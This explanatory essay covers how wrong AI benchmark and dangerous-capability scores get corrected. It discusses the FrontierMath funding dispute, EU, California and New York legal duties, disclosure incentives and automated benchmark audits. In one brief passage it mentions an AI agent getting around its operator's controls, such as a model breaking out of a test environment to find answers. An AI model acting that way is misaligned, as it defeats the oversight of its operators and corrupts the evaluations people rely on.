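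More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, and many didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. An Epoch contractor complained about this on an internet forum, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that the critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to FrontierMath in training o3, but the company hadn't answered by publication, a month after the o3 announcement.

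Epoch later gave a fuller account, saying that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Only the company's name was secret, so most of the blame for leaving them uninformed falls on Epoch.

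This account also corrected Besiroglu's apology, which had implied that a set of problems "unseen" by OpenAI already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set. He believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on those problems. OpenAI would still see the questions in that set, but not the solutions.

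OpenAI had promised not to train on FrontierMath, but only verbally. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one with the highest score, much as a company can do on LMArena.

A set of 50 problems with secret solutions can expose a greatly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one. A model that truly solves 25% of problems would get 12 or 13 of the 50 right, with a standard error of about six percentage points. If OpenAI's model solved only five, the company's figure would look doubtful. If it solved ten, nobody could tell whether the developer had gained an unfair advantage or the lower score was due to chance.

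### What lets an evaluator disagree

Although OpenAI had paid for the problems, Epoch published a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's, two days after it could use the model. The clause that let Epoch test any model and publish the results probably mattered more than the funding. Epoch had been unable to test o3 since December because OpenAI controlled access, and an evaluator with no funding from OpenAI would have faced the same restriction.

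Epoch AI's evaluation of Grok 4 in July 2025 also suggests that a paying developer can get an unwelcome result. Epoch disclosed that Grok 4's developer, xAI, had paid for the work and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and had committed to publishing whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, solving one problem out of 48. Connection errors affected eight of the 48, and Epoch generally marked such attempts wrong because it was short of time. Judging by its success rate on the other 40, Grok 4 would probably have solved none of those eight.

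ARC Prize was in a similar position. It had announced the December version's scores at an OpenAI event, and OpenAI gave it credits for further testing. It still published the released model's much lower scores.

These examples can't show that money has no influence. An evaluator that dropped an awkward test to keep a customer would leave no public trace, so the known cases are skewed towards evaluators that spoke up. Funding can also affect which tests an evaluator builds and when it runs them, even if it reports every figure honestly. Disclosure helps readers judge the influence of funding, and is most useful beside the scores. Epoch AI now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

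That exclusive access still limits who can disagree. Because Epoch can't share OpenAI's problems freely, other researchers can't rerun the full test or look for faulty questions, and FrontierMath had many faulty questions for a long time. Sakana AI's critics, by contrast, needed only a graphics chip and the published code to check its figure.

Review before publication can restrict what an evaluator publishes even when the evaluator has full access, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment showed. A developer may have good security reasons for redacting evidence, but a reader can't tell whether it did so for security or to avoid embarrassment. A contract can reduce the problem by letting the developer remove only confidential details, setting a deadline for its review, and allowing the evaluator to state publicly whether the redactions changed its conclusions.

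An outside evaluator can talk privately with a developer and still be independent. The CORE-Bench correction, for example, began with a message from an Anthropic researcher to the HAL team. An outsider whose result differs from a developer's figure can likewise send the developer its own settings and task-level results and set a publication date. The developer can usually identify a difference in test conditions in a few days, and the outsider can publish even if the developer doesn't reply.

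## What laws, standards and contracts require

Most evaluators have no legal duty to correct a wrong score. A university team or nonprofit will rarely break any law by leaving one on its website. Companies that train the largest models have some duties, but these mainly concern what they tell regulators, customers and investors, so a wrong score matters legally when it makes one of those statements wrong.

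An invented case helps to compare the rules. On October 1, 2026, a large developer releases a model and reports that it scored 40% on a 100-question test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 50%. On November 2, its staff find that the grader rejected 15 correct answers, so the real score is 55%. The developer does business in the European Union, California and New York.

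### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a plain duty to correct errors. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep its technical documentation up to date, including the results of evaluations, and to give it to regulators on request. The developer in the example would have to change the figure from 40% to 55% in its own files. The article sets no deadline for the correction and doesn't require the developer to publish it.

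The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a guide to complying with the act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI), has more detailed provisions for models that could cause large-scale harm. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the relevant evaluation results, a justification for accepting the model's risks, and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification.

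The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". This happens if one of the listed conditions is met, or if new developments suggest that the risk assessment was "materially inaccurate". The second case covers the example even if the developer never listed a score of 50% as a condition. If the score had risen only from 40% to 43%, the developer could probably have argued that its justification still held and left the report unchanged.

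The developer should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and must give the AI Office access to it within five business days of a "confirmed update". The five days therefore seem to start when the developer finishes the update, not when it finds the error. Besides correcting the number, the developer has to redo the full risk assessment and add a changelog with a version number and date. This thoroughness gives a developer a reason to spend weeks on an error that it could have reported in one line.

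The Code also allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office promptly receives an interim report and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The stated purpose of the delay is to help developers bring models to market, so the delay may not apply to a correction made a month after release.

For a developer's most capable models, the Code calls for an updated report at least every six months, but the developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities haven't changed since the last report. In the example, the model could always score 55%, and only the developer's knowledge of it has changed. Read literally, the exemption therefore removes the six-month deadline when a report was wrong from the start, leaving only the duty to update within a reasonable time.

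The AI Office might find the error itself, since developers' reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 15 of 100 answers are misgraded, five samples have a 56% chance of including at least one. The Office can ask for more, and 20 samples would raise the chance to about 97%. Someone would still have to notice that the rejected answer was right. Outsiders have less information, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the Code calls for a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce these risks.

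Signing the Code is voluntary. Most of the large American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the act, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Those powers include requests for information and model recalls. Under the act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

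### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. SB 53 has no clause on correcting that summary later, and the developer must publish a new one only for a new or substantially modified model.

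SB 53 bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators added this exemption by amendment. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

The exemption probably protects the October 1 statement if the developer had tested its grader with ordinary care. It wouldn't protect a developer that repeated the 40% figure after November 2, for example in the next model's system card. SB 53 doesn't settle whether leaving the old summary online counts as making the statement again, so a cautious developer would mark the figure as wrong.

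Another part of SB 53 may have more effect in the example. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and can face the same penalty if it doesn't. If the framework promises stronger safeguards at 50%, the developer learns on November 2 that it isn't keeping that promise. It then has to add the safeguards, though it can do so without telling the public why.

A developer could use the same provision to bind itself to correct mistakes. If it promised in its framework to publish a notice within five business days of confirming an error in a dangerous-capability score, California's attorney general could enforce that promise. The developer could later remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

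Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. If a summary relied on the faulty score, the next one is the natural place to correct it. The 15-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" doesn't apply to a wrong score, because SB 53's definition requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer. A developer that finds a mistake in an incident report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to.

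Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, but would have trouble learning from outside the company that a developer knew its score was wrong. SB 53 therefore bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess these risks for reporting a violation to the attorney general, or using a contract to stop them from reporting one.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same ban on false statements and the same good-faith exemption, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. The governor signed this version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In November 2026, it does not yet bind the developer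 in the example.

The original version of the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review describes it, barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in documents under the act. The amended text drops the knowledge requirement, but also the reference to omissions. A developer that knew about an error and did not disclose it in its next required document would have been easier to pursue under the original.

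### Customers and investors

Consumer-protection law applies to advertised accuracy, whatever the size of the company. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims without proving that the company knew they were false. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general writing. The final order, from August 2025, barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and required it to email customers about the settlement. This duty to notify customers applies only to Workado.

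This law applies more clearly to an advertisement with an inflated coding score than to the invented case, where the faulty score made the model look less capable. The developer would have a problem under this law if it had marketed the model as safe because the model fell below the threshold.

When a company sells shares, publicly or privately, it is subject to Rule 10b-5, the main federal anti-fraud rule in securities law. The rule prohibits false statements and half-truths about facts that matter to investors, but only if the company acted knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake isn't fraud. Some courts also recognize a duty to correct. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court said this duty arises when a company believes a statement is true and later learns that it was false when made. A benchmark score that the company later finds was wrong fits this description.

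A company listing its shares faces a stricter rule. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it can be liable for a significant misstatement in its registration statement, the document it files before selling the shares, even if it didn't know about the mistake. If that document included the 40% figure or a conclusion based on it, the developer would need to correct it before the sale. The main dispute would be whether investors would care about the error. They probably would if the true score meant restricting the product, but not if it differed by only a tenth of a point.

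### Standards for evaluators

Standards for AI evaluations give much more advice on avoiding errors than on correcting published ones, and none of those described below is binding. The best known in the United States comes from a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, and NIST took comments on it until March 31. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. None of the three covers what to do when a reported result turns out to be wrong.

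The most direct advice for outside evaluators is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which government bodies from nine countries and the EU developed. It advises evaluators to look for faults while a test is running, document each one, decide whether to rerun the affected parts, and record their response. It doesn't extend these steps to faults found after publication, though the same steps would work.

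The document recommends keeping the model's full inputs and outputs, the grader's logs, and the exact version of the code and the model, which would make a later correction much easier. With those records, the developer in the example could regrade every attempt in an afternoon. The document also recommends changing the last digit of the version number for a bug fix, as Epoch AI did for its January repair of FrontierMath. It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's scores and investigate large differences, which could uncover mistakes on either side.

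STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, lists what a developer should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, including how it built and graded them. These disclosures would give outsiders a better chance of spotting a faulty grader, but STREAM sets no procedure for correcting a published report.

Two newer federal efforts don't fill this gap. On October 16, 2026, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include notifying the government. They apply when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's controls, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. A model that broke out of a test environment to find the answers could meet that definition. A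 broken grader couldn't, even if it did more damage to the score. On November 24, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people do things. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI.)

The White House also announced on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reported the next day, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the White House had not released the document. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the framework covers corrections.

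### What journals and conferences do

Scholarly publishing has more developed rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journal editors and publishers, advises editors to publish a correction when a small part of an otherwise reliable paper is wrong. They should retract a paper when there is clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, even if the cause was an honest mistake. COPE advises an expression of concern when the evidence is inconclusive or an investigation will take a long time.

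These categories work well for AI evaluations. METR's change to its curve-fitting code was a correction, and Epoch AI's May warning about FrontierMath was in effect an expression of concern. In the invented case, the developer could correct the score but should retract the conclusion that the model was below the threshold. Calling both steps a correction would be accurate but would make the change sound small.

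COPE's guidance is for journals, and few system cards appear in one. Many evaluation papers are on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that authors post without waiting for peer review). Authors can post a new version at any time. If they withdraw a paper, arXiv adds a version with a withdrawal notice and keeps the earlier ones available. This prevents silent edits, but authors largely decide whether to correct a mistake.

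Machine-learning conferences have no common rule for correcting published papers. The ACL Anthology, which hosts papers from the main conferences on language processing, has one of the clearer systems. Authors can attach a short erratum or replace the paper with a revised version. If they replace it, the site keeps the original and adds an explanation of the change. It marks retractions separately.

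### Contracts

Contracts can fill some of these gaps, but many make corrections harder. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes agreements that give the agency access to companies' models before and after release and provide for confidential sharing of evaluation results. If NIST found the faulty grader under such an agreement, it could tell the developer at once, but might not be allowed to tell anyone else.

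The state law SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract required the developer to keep a test result secret, the state might not be able to penalize the developer for leaving that result out of a published summary.

An outside evaluator can ask for a correction clause before it starts work. The clause could require each side to report suspected errors to the other within a fixed period, such as three business days, and could allow the evaluator to publish corrections to its own findings without the developer's approval. It should also require the developer to update any system card that quotes the result, since the evaluator can't edit that document.

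### Who must be told, and by when

The dates below assume that the developer in the example has signed the EU's Code and finishes updating its Model Report on November 23.

| Who | What the developer owes them | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Updated Model Report, with a changelog | November 30 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A corrected assessment of internal use, if it relied on the score | Probably the next summary, normally within three months |
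| New York | Nothing under the RAISE Act yet | The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Investors | A corrected figure, if it matters to them | Before the company sells shares |
| Outside evaluators and customers | Whatever their contracts require | Set by contract |
| The public | No correction notice, but the developer must not repeat the 40% | None |

Even if the developer met these deadlines, by November 30 the public would have had access to the model for two months, including four weeks after the developer knew the model had crossed the threshold. The developer should add the safeguards first, since its own framework already requires them. It could also send the AI Office a short warning on November 2 and publish the same text once the safeguards are in place: "We reported a score of 40%. Our grader was faulty, and the correct score is 55%, which is above our threshold for stronger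 safeguards."

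## Why mistakes go uncorrected and what changes that

The developer in the invented case has no deadline for disclosing its faulty grader, and disclosure would reveal that its model had crossed a safety threshold. Most evaluators face a milder version of the same choice. Correcting a wrong figure takes work and may hurt their reputation immediately, while leaving it in place usually does them no harm until somebody notices it.

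### What a correction costs

Developers have the most to lose from a correction around a launch. Journalists and customers compare a new model with its rivals in the first few weeks, and a corrected score can move it out of first place in a table. Rivals may have similar errors in their own scores, but they keep their positions if they haven't checked for them. A few months later the developer releases another model, and correcting the old score can seem hardly worth the effort. Outsiders can't measure how often developers reason this way, because companies don't announce the errors they decide not to correct.

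Outside evaluators have less at stake than developers in which model scores best, but they rely on developers for early access and some also rely on them for funding. An evaluator that admits a mistake may give a developer an excuse to dismiss its next unwelcome result. But an evaluator has little to offer except figures that people believe, so it would lose more than a developer would if someone caught it hiding an error.

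Benchmark authors mostly lack the time to fix mistakes and get little credit for doing so. Many are academics who moved on to other projects when their paper came out. Fixing ten tasks can mean rerunning dozens of models, and this work rarely leads to a new paper. The NeurIPS post *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that novelty, the field's usual standard, doesn't easily reward people who check published results.

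In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a researcher who discovered that a new training method had beaten the standard one only in a comparison where the new method's developers had tuned the standard one badly. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought other researchers wouldn't value one. In another case, later work showed that a formula in an influential OpenAI paper gave only an upper limit for a quantity it was supposed to calculate exactly. Other studies had already used the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no attempt to recheck those studies.

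Readers add to the problem when they treat corrections as a sign of carelessness. Suppose one evaluator makes ten mistakes in a year and discloses eight, while another makes twenty and discloses two. To these readers, the first looks four times as careless, although it made half as many mistakes. Who found the corrected errors is a better guide to an evaluator's care than how many there were. An evaluator that found most of them itself is probably still looking for more.

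### When disclosure pays

Suppose a developer learns that a coding score it has published is three points too high. Disclosing the error would cost it *C* in staff time, lost sales and embarrassment. If someone else exposed the error and showed that the developer had known, the cost would be *E*. If *p* is the chance of that happening, a developer that cared only about its own costs would disclose when

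$$C < pE, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{E}$$

Many people correct mistakes because they think they should, whatever it costs them. The formula shows when self-interest would lead to the same decision.

If disclosing an error cost $2 million and having it exposed by someone else cost $10 million (both figures are invented), disclosure would be cheaper on average when the chance of exposure, *p*, was above 20%. If *n* outsiders check the score and each has an independent chance *r* of finding the error, then *p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table applies this to four situations.

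| Situation | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Does disclosure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data, one rival reruns the test (*r* = 5%) | 5% | $0.5 million | No |
| Public transcripts and code, 20 people check (*r* = 3%) | 46% | $4.6 million | Yes |
| The same 20 people use AI audits (*r* = 10%) | 88% | $8.8 million | Yes |
| All 20 rely on the same AI audit | 10% | $1.0 million | No |

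Publishing the data makes the biggest difference because it lets many people check for errors. Audits that are easy to run help further, but only if they differ from one another. Twenty people who rely entirely on one tool will find no more errors than one person would, because they will all miss the same ones.

Reducing the cost of disclosure works as well as making exposure more likely. If a developer already keeps a changelog and readers are used to seeing corrections in it, disclosure might cost only $0.4 million. Disclosure would then cost less than silence even in the first row, where silence has an expected cost of $0.5 million.

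The model also shows why a developer might prefer not to look for errors. If an outsider exposes a mistake the developer didn't know about, the damage might be only $3 million. With 20 people checking by hand, the expected cost is about $1.4 million, less than the $2 million it costs to find and disclose the error. With varied AI audits, the expected cost rises to $2.6 million, and looking becomes worthwhile. A developer that checks its scores and hides the errors it finds runs the greatest risk, so open data may encourage some developers to stop checking unless outsiders are good at finding errors.

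A coding score loses most of its commercial value when the next model arrives, so a developer may care only about the chance that an error is exposed before then. An outsider who finds the error a year later still improves the record but does little to change the developer's incentives.

### How much AI audits can find

Auditing tasks with language models has become very cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a program that gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software setup, and asks it to find contradictions between them. Auditing 50 complex biology tasks with five models cost less than $15, or 30 cents a task. At that rate, checking the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $220, or more if its tasks need longer prompts.

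BenchGuard also found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. The creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs as chemical formulas in SMILES notation, but the grading script looked for the drug's ordinary name, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

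Experts had separately identified 24 faults in the 50 biology tasks, and the five models together found 20 of them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single model in BenchGuard found 13. Using several models therefore helps a good deal. If all five had been as good as the best one and had missed faults independently, together they would have found about 98% of the faults. They found fewer partly because the other models were weaker, and probably also because the models missed some of the same faults.

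Wang and colleagues built an auditing tool and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 8,819 tasks (25.7%). The share ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in tests of safety and alignment, where grading is often more complicated. People have checked only a small fraction of the tool's judgments.

The best check of the tool used Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently proposed repairs. The tool found 14 of the 21 faults that the team counted in those repairs. It also flagged tasks that the maintainers hadn't. The team reviewed 11 of these extra findings by hand and found that eight were clearly right. The tool's findings are therefore worth investigating but aren't reliable enough to justify changing scores automatically.

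Checking the findings now takes the most work. If an expert needed half an hour for each of the 8,819 flagged tasks, the review would take about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. An outsider can produce a long list of suspected faults in an afternoon and leave the maintainers to sort through it. These audits also can't examine private tasks without the evaluator's help, and checking a task wouldn't reveal a mistake like the one in METR's curve-fitting code.

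### Which errors developers look for

A developer benefits from correcting errors that make its model look worse than it is, so it has a strong reason to look for them. It has much less reason to look for errors that make the model look better. This can bias the model's score upward even if every correction is right.

Suppose a test has ten faults that each lower a model's score by one point and ten that each raise it by one point. The faults cancel out, so the published score is correct. The developer investigates the disappointing results thoroughly and finds eight of the faults that lower the score but only two of those that raise it. After it fixes these ten, the score is six points too high.

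Mistakes can go uncorrected even when nobody is dishonest. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021), the personality psychologist Richard Lucas describes a study of what extraverts enjoy, in which he and a colleague excluded some participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds that explanation convincing, but admits that they would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they wanted. He now thinks they should have run the study again with clearer instructions.

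AI developers can be in the same position when a model scores lower than they expected. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed, for example, and found real faults. The same question should come up after an unexpectedly high score. Wang and colleagues found that removing flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, so a developer can usually expect an audit to help its scores. (Removing sound but difficult tasks would also raise scores, so the increase doesn't show that the flags were right.)

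Developers have the opposite incentive when they test for dangerous capabilities. A high score may require a developer to add safeguards or delay a release, so the developer has more reason to look for errors that made the model seem too capable. In the invented case, the grader's mistake produced a convenient score of 40%, which a developer might not have examined closely.

Developers sometimes correct errors that had raised their own scores, as Anthropic did with its BrowseComp results. But those corrections changed the scores by less than a percentage point, so they show little about what a developer would do if a correction took away its lead. An evaluator can reduce the bias by deciding what to check before it sees the score and by checking passes as carefully as failures. Rivals can also help, because they have the opposite motive and will look hardest at a competitor's successes.

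### What happens to scientists who admit mistakes

There is little direct evidence on how corrections affect AI evaluators, but researchers have studied how they affect scientists. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin et al., 2013) examined whether retracting one paper hurts the reputation of an author's earlier work. The study covered 667 retracted papers and 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by the same authors. It matched the earlier papers with others from the same field and year that had received similar numbers of citations before the retraction, and compared the two groups afterwards.

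When someone else reported the problem that led to a retraction, the authors' earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their yearly citations. The loss was 4.7% in the first two years and grew to 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers showed no statistically significant loss. Self-reported cases made up about 22% of the retractions in the database.

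Five or more years after retraction, yearly citations to the retracted papers themselves were down 86% if the retraction was self-reported and 82% if it wasn't. Self-reporting therefore seems to protect an author's other work but not the retracted paper.

These results give a rough estimate of *C* and *E*, measured in citations. The average retracted paper lost 2.88 citations a year. Authors who didn't report the problem themselves also lost about 2.36 a year across their earlier papers, for a total of 5.24. For an author who cared only about citations, disclosure would be the better choice if the chance of exposure were above 2.88/5.24, or 55%. The yearly loss across earlier papers later rose to 5.39, which would lower the threshold to about 35% if the loss for the retracted paper stayed the same. For most obscure papers, an author could reasonably expect the chance of exposure to be below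 both thresholds.

The comparison may also make self-reporting look safer than it is. Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, in which case readers would have forgiven them more readily whoever reported them. The study also includes only errors that led to a retraction, so it can't show how authors fare if nobody ever finds their mistake. *Self-correction in science*, a later study of retractions, notes that failed replications seem to affect a paper's citations much less than retractions do, and perhaps not at all.

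In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) tested how admitting to being wrong affects a scientist's reputation. In their experiment, 281 published scientists imagined that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding, which was their own for some participants and another scientist's for the rest. The original scientist then either admitted on social media to having probably been wrong or insisted that the effect was real. Participants rated the damage to that scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage.

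Those who imagined another scientist rated the damage to that scientist's reputation at an average of 2.09 after an admission and 2.38 after a refusal, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Participants also expected more damage to their own reputations (2.87) than they said they would do to someone else's (2.24). Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists exaggerate the danger. Another reading is that people overestimate how forgiving they are. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites a survey of people in the United States as evidence that fears about failed replications may be justified.

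The participants were mostly psychologists recruited through social media and email lists, and they responded to imaginary cases. The more important limitation is that the failed replication was already public in every version of the story. The experiment therefore supports admitting a mistake after someone else has exposed it, but it didn't test disclosing an error that nobody else knows about.

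### Why scientists stay silent

Rohrer and colleagues organized the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which made public some errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden. They invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings, and received 13 statements. In one, Julia Strand reported that an accidental delay in her software had slowed people's responses in one condition of a hearing experiment. The published paper had concluded that watching a moving circle reduced the effort of listening to speech. After Strand corrected the timing, the paper's new title stated that the circle increased the effort.

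An accompanying anonymous survey of 316 scientists found that 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and that this was public knowledge in only 17% of those cases. The survey spread through social media and mailing lists, and people with doubts about their work may have been more likely to answer, so the 44% could be too high for scientists in general.

Respondents who hadn't gone public could give more than one reason. The most common was that they weren't sure enough (68%), followed by the belief that the finding had attracted too little attention to need a correction (46%). A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, a quarter didn't know of a suitable place to publish a correction, and 24% worried about how others would see it. People may understate concern for their own reputation even in an anonymous survey, but fear of embarrassment seems to be only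 part of the problem. A simple form for reporting a suspected error, with "not yet confirmed" as an option, might help as much as reassurance.

These findings apply most directly to academic benchmark authors, who have the same careers and audiences as the scientists studied. They probably apply fairly well to nonprofit evaluators, whose reputations also depend on the accuracy of their published work. Companies differ more from those scientists. Their customers may see only a headline about a mistake, whereas other scientists can judge how easily it could have happened. The employee who finds an error usually can't decide alone to publish a correction. A company may also lose a sale or have to restrict a product, and citation counts don't measure those losses.

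Even so, a large developer publishes hundreds of scores, and customers who catch it hiding one error have reason to doubt the rest. This resembles the damage to scientists' earlier papers. The result of the admission experiment may also apply to developers once an outsider has published convincing evidence of an error. That would be consistent with Sakana AI's quick admission harming it less than Meta's denials harmed Meta, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

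### Paying people to find errors

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. The ERROR programme, based at the University of Bern, does the same for published research. According to Horizons' *Peer Review* (2024), authors who submit a paper receive 250 Swiss francs, and someone who finds a mistake receives between 250 and 2,000. The University of Bern's *ERROR* page says that more serious errors earn more. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports a plan for 100 reviews over four years, mainly of highly cited psychology papers.

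At the highest rate of 2,250 francs per paper, 100 papers would cost 225,000 francs, which the starting budget of 250,000 covers with a little left for administration. This is inexpensive compared with a large AI evaluation, but a bounty on every faulty task could become costly. At $500 each, the 200 or more broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro would cost at least $100,000. A sensible approach would be to run a cheap AI audit first, then pay experts to check its findings and a random sample of the tasks it passed.

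Participation in ERROR is voluntary, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains, so authors who suspect a serious problem can decline. A developer-funded bounty would have the same weakness unless it covered every published score. It should also pay the same for errors that raise scores as for errors that lower them, or it would reproduce the developer's bias.

### Giving critics somewhere to publish

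Schaeffer and colleagues want machine-learning conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers could submit papers that challenge earlier work, including their own, and reviewers would judge them on rigour and importance. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link each critique to the paper it criticized. This would give people credit for work they now post on social media or never publish.

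One objection is that existing tracks already accept important critiques. Schaeffer and colleagues agree, but argue that reviewers are often indifferent to such papers and occasionally have ties to the work being criticized. They acknowledge that their evidence is largely anecdotal. Another objection is that the proposed track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope strict reviewing would keep out.

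Critiques can also be wrong. In one case, researchers claimed that a method for protecting models against deceptive inputs didn't work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. A conference could reduce this risk by requiring critics to publish their code and involving the original authors, though those authors have an interest in rejecting even sound criticism.

NeurIPS has adopted part of the idea by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began as a small experiment in 2018, an official track for 2026. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and NeurIPS welcomes careful failures to reproduce a result as much as successes. NeurIPS says a separate track accepts audits of existing datasets.

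These tracks should help most with academic benchmarks, where critics need publications and errors can persist for years. They are too slow to protect a customer comparing two models in launch week. They also offer little to a company employee who finds a mistake in a system card, because the employee needs a manager's permission more than a place to publish.

### Opening the data, auditing on schedule

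Public transcripts and code let people find errors without looking for them. Two authors in the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, had published the data and code for a study of women's preferences in makeup. A colleague who wanted to use them in a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model, which might never have come out if the files had been private. Within a couple of days, Jones and DeBruine agreed that their main result no longer held, and they asked the journal to retract the paper.

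Publishing an AI evaluation's tasks and answers lets future models learn them. An evaluator can still publish the analysis code and each model's marks without the questions. Outsiders could then catch mistakes in the calculations but not errors in the answer key. To catch wrong answer keys, the evaluator could give a few independent auditors access to the full test and publish everything when it retires the benchmark.

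Scheduled audits counter the temptation not to look for errors. A benchmark's maintainers could promise to check random samples of passes and failures every six months, and again when the best score exceeds 80%, roughly where the HAL team found that automatic grading needed human review. Because the dates and methods are fixed in advance, developers and maintainers can't wait for a disappointing score before checking.

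Independent reruns can raise the chance of exposure without covering every score. In the first row of the earlier table, a developer with private data has a 5% chance of exposure and stays silent. Suppose an independent body also reruns one in five of the developer's published scores, chosen at random, and catches 80% of the errors in them. The chance of exposure rises to just over 20%, enough to make disclosure the better choice for the developer. The developer must not know in advance which scores the body will choose. The 80% catch rate is optimistic for errors caused by wrong answer keys, because a rerun would use the same keys.

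Nobody seems to have tested random reruns or scheduled audits on AI developers, so the case for them rests on this reasoning. Both also need funding. A fund supported by several developers would be less vulnerable to pressure than one that depended on a single company, provided contributors couldn't choose which results it checked.

### The case against correcting everything

Corrections also have drawbacks for readers. If an evaluator publishes 50 notices a year and only two change a conclusion, most readers will stop opening them before they reach those two. Frequent small changes also make a score harder to cite, since it may have changed by a tenth of a point before the citation appears. They also take staff time that could be spent building a better test.

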